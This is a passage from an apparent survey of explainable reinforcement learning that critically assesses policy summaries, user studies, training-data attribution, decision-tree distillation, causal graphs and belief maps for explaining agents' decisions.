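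DISAGREEMENTS can find only differences that appear in situations the agents reach, so it would find none between the lamp and mat policies in their training rooms.

### Starting the agent in another room

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, asked people to predict what an agent would do in a place it hadn't visited in training. The agent moved through a small grid world of four connected rooms. It had learned to reach a goal from the top-left room and usually did, but it usually failed from the room they used for the test.

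Each participant first watched ten episodes, which the researchers chose in one of three ways:

- Random: ordinary episodes that began in the top-left room.
- Critical: episodes from the same starting room that contained the states where the agent was most certain what to do. The measure was the entropy of its action probabilities, which is lowest when one action has nearly all the probability, and not the gap between Q-values.
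- Varied: a hand-written program first walked the agent to a random place that it could reach, and then the agent took over.

Participants then saw the agent in the test room and chose among three videos of what happened next. One showed what the agent really did. The other two came from policies the researchers had written to behave differently. One of these policies always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way. In a second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed or fail from a given starting point.

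| Episodes watched | Picked the real continuation | Participants | Predicted success or failure correctly | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Varied | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |
| None (guessing) | 33.3% | – | 50% | – |

A score of 4% is far worse than guessing, so the random episodes must have led people to a wrong answer. Participants probably chose the video in which the agent succeeds, since they had mostly seen it succeed. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. The "critical" episodes misled people in much the same way, because the agent never entered the test room in any of them.

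How low the scores fell also depended on the wrong options. Viewers who expected the agent to succeed would have found a video of it succeeding tempting. If both wrong options had shown failures, none of the three videos would have matched what these viewers expected, and they might have scored close to 33% by guessing.

People who watched the varied episodes did significantly better than the other groups, but barely better than guessing, even though those episodes included several examples of the agent in the test room. The varied episodes seem to have kept people from being confident in a wrong belief without teaching them much about what the agent does. With ten people in each group, the percentages are only rough estimates.

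The second task showed no significant differences. It used two agents, one that could succeed only from the top-left room and one only from the bottom-right, and asked about all four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, better than any of the groups.

Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were online workers with little time or experience. They also acknowledge that the setting was unusually easy for their method, because the program that moved the agent around already knew the whole map. In a complicated environment, another agent would have to learn to find varied places. The method also can't produce situations that are impossible in the training environment, such as a room with the lamp and the mat on opposite sides.

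### How people fill in the gaps

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked at two ways of predicting an agent's actions from a few examples. A person can copy the action from the most similar example, as in imitation learning. Or they can infer which rewards would explain the examples and then plan what an agent seeking those rewards would do, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Copying requires examples that resemble the situations to be predicted, while inferring a goal requires examples that rule out other goals.

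The researchers wrote programs that predict in each of these ways and chose a summary to suit each program. On nine test questions about a grid of coloured squares, the goal-inferring program got all nine right with its own summary and two with the other summary. The copying program got seven right with its own summary and one with the other.

They then gave the summaries to 147 people, with weaker results. In a disguised simulation of HIV treatment, 78% of participants described some form of copying. They predicted 45% of actions correctly on average from the summary selected for copying and 33% from the one selected for goal inference (guessing would give 25%). On the coloured grid, the choice of summary made no difference (38% and 37%, with guessing at 20%), but the way people reasoned did. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and those who described copying got 27%. Some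 participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions stated that it navigated only by colour.

So a summary that works for one viewer may fail for another, and whoever selects the clips can't be sure which kind of viewer will watch. One response is to teach people more actively. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution. Participants learned how two simulated robots weigh drawbacks against each other, such as driving through mud or taking a longer route. One group predicted the robot's route in practice tests, a second also explained its predictions, and a third first saw a wrong route and had to explain and correct it. The wrong routes were based on mistakes people often made in an earlier study.

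Of 39 participants, 30 returned about a day later for a second test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the first group got worse. Narayan concludes that the technique helps people remember a policy, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and p = 0.23 for the cost of errors), and the data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The technique is still a sensible idea, because ordinary highlights never show what an agent would avoid doing.

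Narayan also found that people who reasoned about rewards generally made the best predictions, much as on Lage and colleagues' grid. But in both studies the agents followed the best possible policy for a reward the researchers had written down, so there was a true goal to infer. The same reasoning would mislead viewers of the CoinRun agent.

### Testing whether people can name the goal

Gyevnar and Towers recommend goal prediction as a measure of understanding, because people can be good at predicting an agent's next action without knowing what it is working towards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put this into practice. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, and for losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people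 saw a game screen with one of four explanations of the agent's behaviour there, and picked its goal from the list:

| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

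The video clearly worked best, though nearly half the answers were still wrong. The reward forecast mostly helped with the agent that was trying to die, the only one with negative rewards, and accuracy was close to chance for the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the network relies on different parts of the screen than viewers expect.

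People's ratings couldn't replace this test. How easy they found the task and how well they thought they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. More confident answers were more accurate when people saw a video, but less accurate when they saw the sentence stating the next action. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a different mismatch in a study of 20 people. Summaries of how several agents work together helped people answer questions about the agents' coordination, but people rated the summaries higher than the baseline only for completeness, and only slightly.

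### Is a summary an explanation at all?

Defenders of highlight videos can argue that faithfulness is the wrong standard for such videos. Amir and Amir wanted to describe which actions an agent takes, and left explaining particular actions to other methods. Lage and colleagues call a summary a "non-causal description" of behaviour. A recording of an agent dodging a ghost is accurate whatever computation produced the dodge. Someone choosing the better of two players needs only an accurate picture of how they behave.

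This defence of the clips is fair, but it doesn't cover how people use them. A summary is meant to represent the whole policy, so viewers use it to predict what the agent will do in other situations. Frost and colleagues' participants watched only genuine recordings, and their predictions were wrong 96% of the time. Viewers also draw conclusions about the agent's goals. One participant in Huber and colleagues' study wrote, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!", and the researchers asked participants which objects mattered to the agent's strategy. To check an answer like that, someone would have to move or remove the ghosts and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

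Choosing clips from altered episodes would help, but the selection rule could still exclude the evidence. Suppose HIGHLIGHTS chose clips of the CoinRun agent from levels with the coin in random places. If the coin affected the agent's Q-values as little as it affected the critic's estimates in Langosco and colleagues' tests, the moments when the agent runs past the coin would count as unimportant, and HIGHLIGHTS would probably leave them out. Randomly chosen clips would be more likely to include them.

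## Tracing a decision back to training episodes

An agent learns its behavior in training, so the episodes it trained on might explain its decisions. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find the episodes responsible for a single decision. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't act until it is trained. In this setting, the influence of episodes can be tested directly by deleting some of them, training again, and checking whether the new agent chooses differently.

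### Retraining without part of the data

Ideally, one would look for the smallest set of episodes whose removal changes the decision. But even 60 episodes have more than a billion billion possible subsets, and each would need its own training run. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore remove groups of similar episodes:

1. Encode each episode. A network that reads sequences turns the observations, actions and rewards into lists of numbers, and the average of these lists is the episode's encoding.
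2. Cluster the encodings with an algorithm called X-means, which also picks the number of clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new agent on everything except that cluster, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights.
4. In the state to be explained, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's.
5. If several tie, pick the one whose training data changed least, and attribute the decision to the cluster missing from its data.

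To measure the change in step 5, they add up the encodings in each dataset, rescale the totals into positive numbers that sum to 1, and compute the distance between the results for the full and reduced datasets. Suppose an agent at a junction goes right:

| Cluster left out | Retrained agent goes | Data distance |
|---|---|---|
| Falling into lava | up | 0.02 |
| Reaching the goal | down | 0.30 |
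| Long detours | right | 0.01 |

Leaving out either of the first two clusters changes the decision. The lava episodes have the smaller data distance, so the method attributes the decision to them.

Deshmukh and colleagues tried this on a small Grid-World with goals and lava, on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. Many of the clusters looked meaningful, such as "falling into the lava" or "filling in oxygen". For one move in the Grid-World they displayed three episodes, only one of which passed through the agent's current square, and concluded that distant experiences can influence a decision. However, they chose those three from the cluster because they matched the agent's current situation. They retrained without the whole cluster rather than without just those three, so the test doesn't show that any of the three mattered. *Behaviour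 Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses similarity to match an action to a cluster of past behaviour, and it has the same weakness, because an episode can resemble a decision without having influenced it.

### Which clusters got the blame

If every cluster taught the agent something useful, leaving one out should lower the agent's start value, which is its estimated return from the beginning of an episode. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the agent trained on all the data matched or exceeded the others in all three environments. Their own results contradict this. Here are the figures for the cluster to which they attributed the most decisions:

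| Environment | Decisions attributed to the cluster | Start value, all data | Start value without the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-World | 50% | 0.306 | 0.305 |
| Seaquest | 31% | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 20% | 131.5 | 135.7 |

The start value tests the attributions only indirectly, because an agent trained without a cluster might find a different route that is just as good. But the Seaquest results are hard to explain this way. Leaving out one cluster cut the start value from 86.0 to 3.0, even though the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster, the smallest share of any.

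The data distance probably accounts for much of this. In Seaquest, the five clusters with the smallest data distances also had the five largest shares of decisions, in the same order apart from one tie. Retraining the agent without any one of the clusters changed its action in about 90% of states or more, so a changed action did little to single out a cluster. The data distance depends only on the episodes, so it would be the same for any agent trained on them.

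The published procedure also names a cluster when no retrained agent changes its action, since all the clusters then tie and the smallest data distance wins. (The Grid-World figures imply that no retrained agent chose differently in at least 18% of states.)

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*. The original code covered only the Grid-World, so they wrote the rest themselves. The Grid-World cluster blamed for the most decisions accounted for 0.500 ± 0.237 of them over five random seeds, so its share often differed greatly between seeds. Removing it lowered the start value from 0.307 to 0.287, a fall of about 6.5%. The claim that less data means a lower start value did not hold in HalfCheetah or in Q*Bert, an Atari game they added. Their short training runs may explain some of this, but the original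 HalfCheetah results don't support the claim either.

Deshmukh and colleagues had also claimed that people agreed with the method to some extent. Ten people who knew the Grid-World well picked an episode from the attributed cluster as the best explanation 70% of the time. The researchers counted the other 30% as people failing to identify what influenced the agent, which assumes that the method was right. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the explanations were plausible. In a later study with 20 people, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could not support the claim that people can identify the responsible episodes.

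Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They affirm that the method is effective, although their participants found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

### Would the agent have changed anyway?

Training involves chance. The network starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so training twice on identical data usually gives two different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore treats a dataset as determining a range of possible models, each with some probability. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of a single run as

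result of one run = average result for that data + noise from training

Suppose that 70% of agents trained on the full data would go right at the junction, and 65% of agents trained without the lava episodes would, so the lava episodes hardly matter. If a researcher trains one agent of each kind independently, the chance that they choose differently is 0.70 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 44%. But two agents trained on the full data would also differ 42% of the time. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake the 44% for strong evidence that the lava episodes were responsible.

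Deshmukh and colleagues gave all their agents the same starting weights, which helps, but removing episodes usually changes which ones are batched together in training, and the runs can then diverge. Agents that learn Q-values may be especially prone to this. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a few learning updates change a typical Atari agent's preferred action in a large fraction of states. Such churn could easily account for some of the 90% difference in Seaquest. The obvious control would be to retrain on all the data with a new seed and count how many actions change.

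Research outside reinforcement learning suggests that a proper test can take many training runs. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from the starting weights and the order of the data often hides the influence of a single training example. They recommend trusting an attribution only when the influence is consistent despite that noise, which was rare in their experiments. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a careful check of 50 examples with a small language model. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. They kept the starting weights and the rest of every batch the same within each seed. Removing a whole cluster should have a larger effect than removing one example, so fewer seeds might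 be enough, but one run per cluster is still very little.

### Backups and boundaries

The method can miss episodes that are redundant, as the missile and the alarm light were, and more seeds wouldn't fix this. Suppose two clusters both teach an agent to avoid lava, one with episodes from the left of the grid and the other with episodes from the right. If either cluster is enough on its own, removing just one won't change the decision, so the method attributes the decision to neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note as a limitation that the method considers only one cluster at a time.

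The answer therefore depends on how the clustering algorithm groups the episodes. If it had put all the lava episodes in one cluster, removing that cluster would have changed the decision. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a different algorithm, DBSCAN, which groups points that lie close together, removing the most-blamed cluster barely changed the start value. No way of dividing the episodes is obviously correct, so an attribution that changes with the clustering algorithm is weak evidence about any particular group.

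### The data and the finished network

Even with enough seeds and no redundancy, retraining shows how different data would have changed what the agent learned. This is worth knowing, particularly if you suspect that bad recordings taught the agent a bad habit, but it doesn't show what the trained network computes when it chooses an action.

In the room with the lamp and the mat, suppose an experimenter deletes every training episode in which the food was on the left, and the retrained agent no longer goes left. Those episodes mattered, but the result would be the same whether the original agent follows the lamp or the mat.

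The reverse error is possible too. If an agent retrained without some episodes makes the same choice, it may have learned another way to make that choice. The original agent could still depend on something it learned from the deleted episodes. Testing that would require intervening on the original network, whereas retraining produces a new one.

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) moves further from the original agent. It explains agents that balance two objectives, such as speed and saving energy. The method records an expert agent's behaviour, trains a smaller stand-in to imitate it, and then retrains the stand-in, leaving out one cluster of behaviour at a time. The removed episodes are examples of what the expert does, not the data it was trained on.

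In HalfCheetah, with both objectives weighted equally, removing a cluster of short, slow hops raised the stand-in's speed score from 1,781 to 2,387 and lowered its energy-saving score from 2,129 to 1,813. (The paper's discussion accidentally reverses this result.) Watching clips from the cluster confirmed that the hops were slow. The result makes sense for an imitator, which will probably make fewer slow hops if it sees fewer. It is less clear whether the result shows how the expert trades speed for energy.

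The stand-in doesn't always match the expert well, either. In one setting of a swimming task, the expert scored 51 for the first objective and the stand-in scored 70. Removing clusters changed the stand-in's score by 4 to 19 points, so the imitation error was about as large as the biggest effect. The paper gives one value per agent and no variation across seeds. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch may make their explanations less faithful to the expert.

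### Agents that gather their own data

Most of the agents discussed so far learned by acting, so deleting an episode changes the policy, which changes where the agent goes next and what it can learn from later. For example, an agent that never found a key in its tenth game might not open a door in its hundredth. Retraining on the original recordings without the tenth game would miss this effect, because the later recordings came from an agent that had found the key.

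*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at only a short stretch of training. It studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that works in rounds. In each round the agent collects experience with its current policy, then updates the policy several times on that experience, within limits on how far the policy can change. The data stay fixed during the updates, so the paper examines only how each record affected that round's updates. A record is usually a single step, with its state, action, reward and some estimates.

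They don't retrain to get the scores. Instead they compare two gradients, which are lists of how strongly, and in which direction, a change to each weight would affect something:

influence of a record = sum, over the updates that use it, of (gradient of the target · gradient of the training objective for that record)

The target can be the log-probability of a particular action in a given state. Suppose a network has two weights, and the target's gradient is (1, −1). A record with gradient (2, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so training on it makes the action slightly more likely. A record with gradient (−1, 2) scores −1 − 2 = −3, so training on it makes the action less likely. A second target is a proxy for the agent's return. It rises when actions with better-than-average estimated results become more likely.

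Using the second target, Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In one maze, the agent had moved away from the goal, but the algorithm had rated the move as better than average. They checked this in a simpler game, FrozenLake, by continuing the game many times from the same states and actions to get better estimates. Many of the harmful records had advantage estimates with the wrong sign, so training was encouraging bad moves or discouraging good ones.

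They then removed records with negative scores and repeated the round's updates from the same starting policy, which consistently improved the agent's return. Filtering in every round let agents match ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds, although the researchers reported only the best of several filtering levels. Removing a similar number of records at random made training worse than usual, so the scores did help identify harmful records. But removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because influences don't simply add up, which is the same problem that redundant episodes pose.

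These tests all concern the agent's return, so they provide much less support for explanations of single actions. Hu and colleagues studied single actions by tracking which training records most influenced a simulated car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, these were records in which slowing down had seemed to work well or other actions had seemed to work badly, whatever the traffic. Later, they came mainly from similar situations, with a car close in front. Once the behavior was well established, most influence scores were near zero and mostly noise.

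So for a fully trained agent, this method may find no records responsible for a habit, because the agent acquired the habit many rounds earlier. Hu and colleagues also concede that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation. We can't infer from a record's score of −3 how the final agent would have behaved without that record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to supply that interpretation in *RL-IF* by estimating what would happen after several more rounds if a record were missing. Their formula accounts for the effect on later updates and on the new experience the altered policy would collect. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records that looked harmful within one round helped in the long run.

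They tested the estimates by removing sets of records, retraining over two rounds with newly collected experience, and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. These are the rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the predictions put the effects in exactly the right order:

| Method | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| Gradient comparison that ignores later effects | 0.055 | 0.138 |
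| RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF is clearly better than the simpler method, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and two rounds are a tiny part of a normal training run. Noise in the retraining probably lowers all the scores somewhat. Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the effect on future experience made almost no difference to the correlations, which is encouraging because that effect is the hardest to trace. They caution that this may not hold in other settings.

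Filtering with these estimates still cut the experience needed to match ordinary training by an average of 42.8% across six tasks. Scores can be good enough for removing bad data in bulk even if they are often wrong about individual records. Explaining why an agent took one particular action requires the individual scores to be right.

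## Stand-in models: decision trees, causal graphs and intended outcomes

Researchers used stand-ins like Rajapakse and colleagues' long before 2026, usually decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", that ends in an action. Anyone can trace how it reached an action. Whether the tree also explains the network depends on how the two match.

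### Fitting a tree to an agent

The best-known method is VIPER. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it because they wanted policies they could prove safe, and proofs about trees are much easier than proofs about networks. It works like this:

1. Let the trained network play some episodes, and record each state with the action the network took.
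2. Weight each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, so that states where a mistake would be costly count for more.
3. Draw a sample of the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree that predicts the network's actions in that sample.
4. Let the tree play. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each, and add them to the earlier records.
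5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

Because of step 4, the tree also has examples from the states that its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn to recover.

With the weights, the tree can leave out details that hardly affect the score, which keeps it small. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to win every point, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

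### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose a network drives a delivery robot for 100 steps, 95 of them in an open corridor and five beside a staircase. A wrong move costs up to 0.1 points in the corridor and up to 9 beside the stairs. Here are three trees that imitate the network:

| Tree | How it drives | Actions matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always straight on | 95% | Falls down the stairs |
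| B | Turns away from the stairs, but often takes a different line along the corridor | 70% | Delivers the parcel |
| C | Turns away when it detects the yellow tape in front of the stairs, and otherwise drives like the network | 100% | Delivers the parcel |

Tree A matches most of the agent's actions but earns no reward. Tree B earns as much reward as the agent, even though it matches far fewer of the agent's actions. Tree B scores higher under VIPER's weights because the stairs make up only 5% of the recorded states but carry about 83% of the total weight (45 out of 54.5).

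Tree C matches the network's actions and reward but may still have the wrong mechanism. If the network responds to the drop in the floor and ignores the tape, the explanation "it turned because of the tape" is false. Removing the tape would reveal this, because the tree would drive down the stairs and the network wouldn't. VIPER doesn't compare the conditions in the tree with the network's computations.

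Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy can match almost all of another policy's actions and still earn none of its reward. In their example, a corridor has a prize at its right end and a slightly larger one down a turning near its left end. The best policy walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy at only one step, but it misses the turning and earns nothing, whereas one that always goes right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

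Their Pong tree won every point, but that doesn't show that it chose its moves the way the network it copied did. The network saw the whole screen, whereas the tree received only measurements of the ball and its own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that some Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. If this network did so too, the tree couldn't have shown it, because the opponent's paddle wasn't among its inputs.

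A tree can also have faults that the network lacks. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in ordinary tests. A program that checks logical formulas then found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavers and may miss the ball. The network didn't make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may have other faults that nobody has found.

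Agreement with the agent's actions is still a common test. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules from an agent's recorded behaviour and scores them by "activation rate", which measures how well the rules fit what the agent does. The paper criticizes some earlier summaries for lacking a formal check against the agent's true decision process. But rules can have a high activation rate without reflecting that process, just as tree C can match every action without reflecting it.

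### Running the tree instead of the network

A good answer to these problems is to discard the network and let the tree control the robot. The explanation is then the policy itself, so it can't misdescribe the policy, and any proof about the tree applies to the system people use. A tree that never tests the coin's position can't be seeking the coin, so with such a tree in CoinRun, researchers could have ruled out coin-seeking without moving the coin.

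*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes a large comparison of small programs that imitate expert networks. Making a policy more interpretable didn't necessarily make it perform worse, and sometimes it performed better. No single type of program gave the best balance of interpretability and performance across tasks, so a developer has to try several. The comparison used automatic proxies for simulatability instead of human readers, but its conclusions were similar to those of user studies.

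Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, give a clearer picture of what happens as tasks get harder. Their method divides the possible states into regions and fits a simple linear formula for the action in each one. It adds regions where the network's critic rates the formula's actions poorly. These are averages over 20 runs:

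| Task | Network's return | Return with linear formulas | Number of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner and avoid a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| Rock a car out of a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 |
| Land a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 |
| Walk on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 |

The walking robot lost 28% of its return. More formulas didn't help, since a version that placed its regions at random used about 364 formulas and scored only 195.

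Readability suffers as well. One run on the car task produced just three formulas, and a person can work through them. In the middle region the force on the car is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × speed − 1.567

When the car is at rest at position −0.573, near the bottom of the valley, the force is about −0.5, so the car first backs up the left-hand slope to gather speed for the climb on the right. A reader couldn't predict the walking robot's movements this way from its 117 formulas, each with 24 inputs. Deproost and colleagues admit that the robot's pattern of regions is hard to interpret.

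Large trees have the same problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes tracing a single decision from simulating a policy, which means predicting what it will do. Someone can trace any decision of VIPER's Pong tree by answering at most 16 questions, but can't simulate the policy by holding all 769 nodes in mind. For HalfCheetah, the running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, below the network's score of 4,189.

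A tree also needs named inputs, such as the position of the ball. For games played from screen images, recent systems usually assume that a deep network has already identified the objects. If that network puts the ball in the wrong place, the tree's reasoning will be wrong, even though it is easy to follow.

Using the decision tree in place of the network is probably the best choice when a small model performs well enough and its inputs are ordinary measurements. It doesn't help someone who needs to know why a network already in service took a particular action.

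### What a causal graph describes

A decision tree gives the conditions for an action but not its purpose, which causal graphs are meant to supply. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues made a causal graph for an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game about building bases and armies.

A person first draws the graph, which links nine quantities through four actions. For example, the action "build a supply depot" labels an arrow from the number of workers to the number of depots. While the agent trains, regression models learn from its experience how much each action changes the quantity its arrow points to. A program answers "why did it build a supply depot?" by following the arrows from that action to the rewards and reporting the first and last links. It answers "why didn't it build barracks?" by simulating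 the alternative and reporting what differs. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the equations give three as the best number, so the program answers that more depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Saulières lists the hand-drawn graph as this method's shortcoming. A more basic problem is that the equations describe the game rather than the agent's reasons for acting. Depots help an army grow regardless of why they are built, so an agent that built one on a two-minute timer could get the same explanation. The goal in each explanation comes from the rewards at the end of the graph, so every agent explained with this graph is given the goal of destroying units and buildings. If the same method were applied to the CoinRun agent, the explanation would be that it runs right to get the coin.

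In a study with 120 people, participants predicted the agent's next task better with these explanations than with two alternatives. You would expect a good description of the game to have this effect if the agent plays well, because people can work out what a good player would do.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), concedes that the earlier explanations describe what makes an action sensible, which may differ from the agent's own grounds for taking it. The new method fits a small decision tree to the agent's actions, then keeps only the tree's conditions that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. In one example, the tree's reasons for building a depot are that the agent has four units and one barracks. The final explanation drops the barracks as causally irrelevant.

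This filter could remove the most important evidence, because a condition that has no effect on the reward may still affect what the agent does. In the room with two doors, neither the lamp nor the mat affects whether there is food behind a door, so such a filter could delete both from the explanation, including the one the agent follows.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph from recorded games instead of asking a person to draw it. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. Experts choose the features, such as the number of units of each type. For each pair of features, a statistical model predicts how much the second will change, given the first and all the rest. The researchers compare the model's predictions when the first feature is at its average and when it is one standard deviation higher. If nearly all the estimated effects have the same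 sign, they draw an arrow.

In one situation, the graph shows that blue ranged units reduce the number of red heavy units (−0.88) more than blue heavy units do (−0.55). The researchers take this as the blue agent's strategy, and a few steps later a blue ranged unit did destroy a red heavy one. But that would also happen if the agent built ranged units regardless of red's units. To test whether it builds them in response to red heavy units, someone would have to add or remove red heavy units and see whether the agent's production changes.

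Zhang and colleagues say plainly that their graphs are meant to fit the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning. They measure fidelity by predicting the agent's actions. In this test the action is itself a node in the graph, and the features with arrows into it each contribute a prediction, weighted by the strength of the arrow. These are the percentages of actions predicted correctly:

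| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

The causal graph predicted better than an ordinary decision tree in three of the four environments, by 2 to 6 points. Its predictions are respectable, but they are weak evidence that its arrows are correct. Each contributing model also received features that the graph does not count as causes, and those features may account for some of the accuracy. The test covered only moments when the graph had an arrow into the action, which could make the results better than they would be overall. The strategy graph of unit counts has no action node, so the test doesn't measure its fidelity.

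Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried to predict what would happen next in a game. They got all eight questions right with the graph and four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues present this as exploratory. Knowing which units beat which would help with such questions even if the agent had chosen its units for some other reason.

### Two routes with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask what an agent expects its action to lead to. They argue that these expectations cannot be recovered afterwards from the agent's value estimates, and give a short proof by counterexample.

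An agent starts at a junction where going up and going down lead to different forks, each with a reward of 2 on one branch and 1 on the other. The best an agent can do either way is 2, so the Q-values of "up" and "down" are both 2, and so is the value of the junction. One agent may expect to collect the upper 2 and another the lower 2, but the value at the start is the same for both. A value estimate is a sum of future rewards that doesn't record where they came from, so there is no general way to recover the route from the total.

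The proof covers environments with more than one best policy. It considers only a single value estimate, so it is narrower than the paper's claim that after-the-fact explanations of this kind are impossible. Someone with a map of the junctions and all the agent's Q-values could start the agent upwards and see which branch has the higher Q-value at the next fork. Unless the Q-values tie, this gives the route the agent would take.

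Yau and colleagues point out that what will happen can differ from what the agent learned to expect. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. It stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Simulating the real game would not reveal this mistake, because the simulation would show the actual risk rather than the agent's estimate.

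Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Alongside each Q-value they keep a "belief map", H, with an entry for every state and action. The entry is the number of times the agent can expect to take that action in that state from now on, discounted for delay. After each step, both are updated in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

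Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α controls how fast the agent learns. 1ₛₐ is a map with 1 for the action just taken and 0 everywhere else.

If α is 0.5 and the agent collects the upper reward of 2 for the first time, its Q-value for that move rises from 0 to 1, and the map's entry for the move rises from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying the entry by its reward gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that if the Q-values and the map both start at zero, the Q-value always equals the sum of the map's entries, each multiplied by its reward.

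But a wrong map can also pass this check. A map that leads to the upper 2 and one that leads to the lower 2 both give a Q-value of 2, the same ambiguity as before. The reason to trust the recorded map is that the same experience updated it and the Q-value together.

The method can't produce a map for an agent that has already been trained without one. Its guarantee covers only agents that store their Q-values in a table. With a deep network, a second network has to learn the map from a random start, and Yau and colleagues concede that this learned map could misrepresent the agent's intention. The maps also become unwieldy, since even a toy taxi game has 500 states.

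The word "intention" overstates what the map contains, because the agent never uses the map to choose an action. It takes the action with the highest Q-value. The map shows which expected visits make up that Q-value, and Yau and colleagues say they aren't trying to explain the internal computation.

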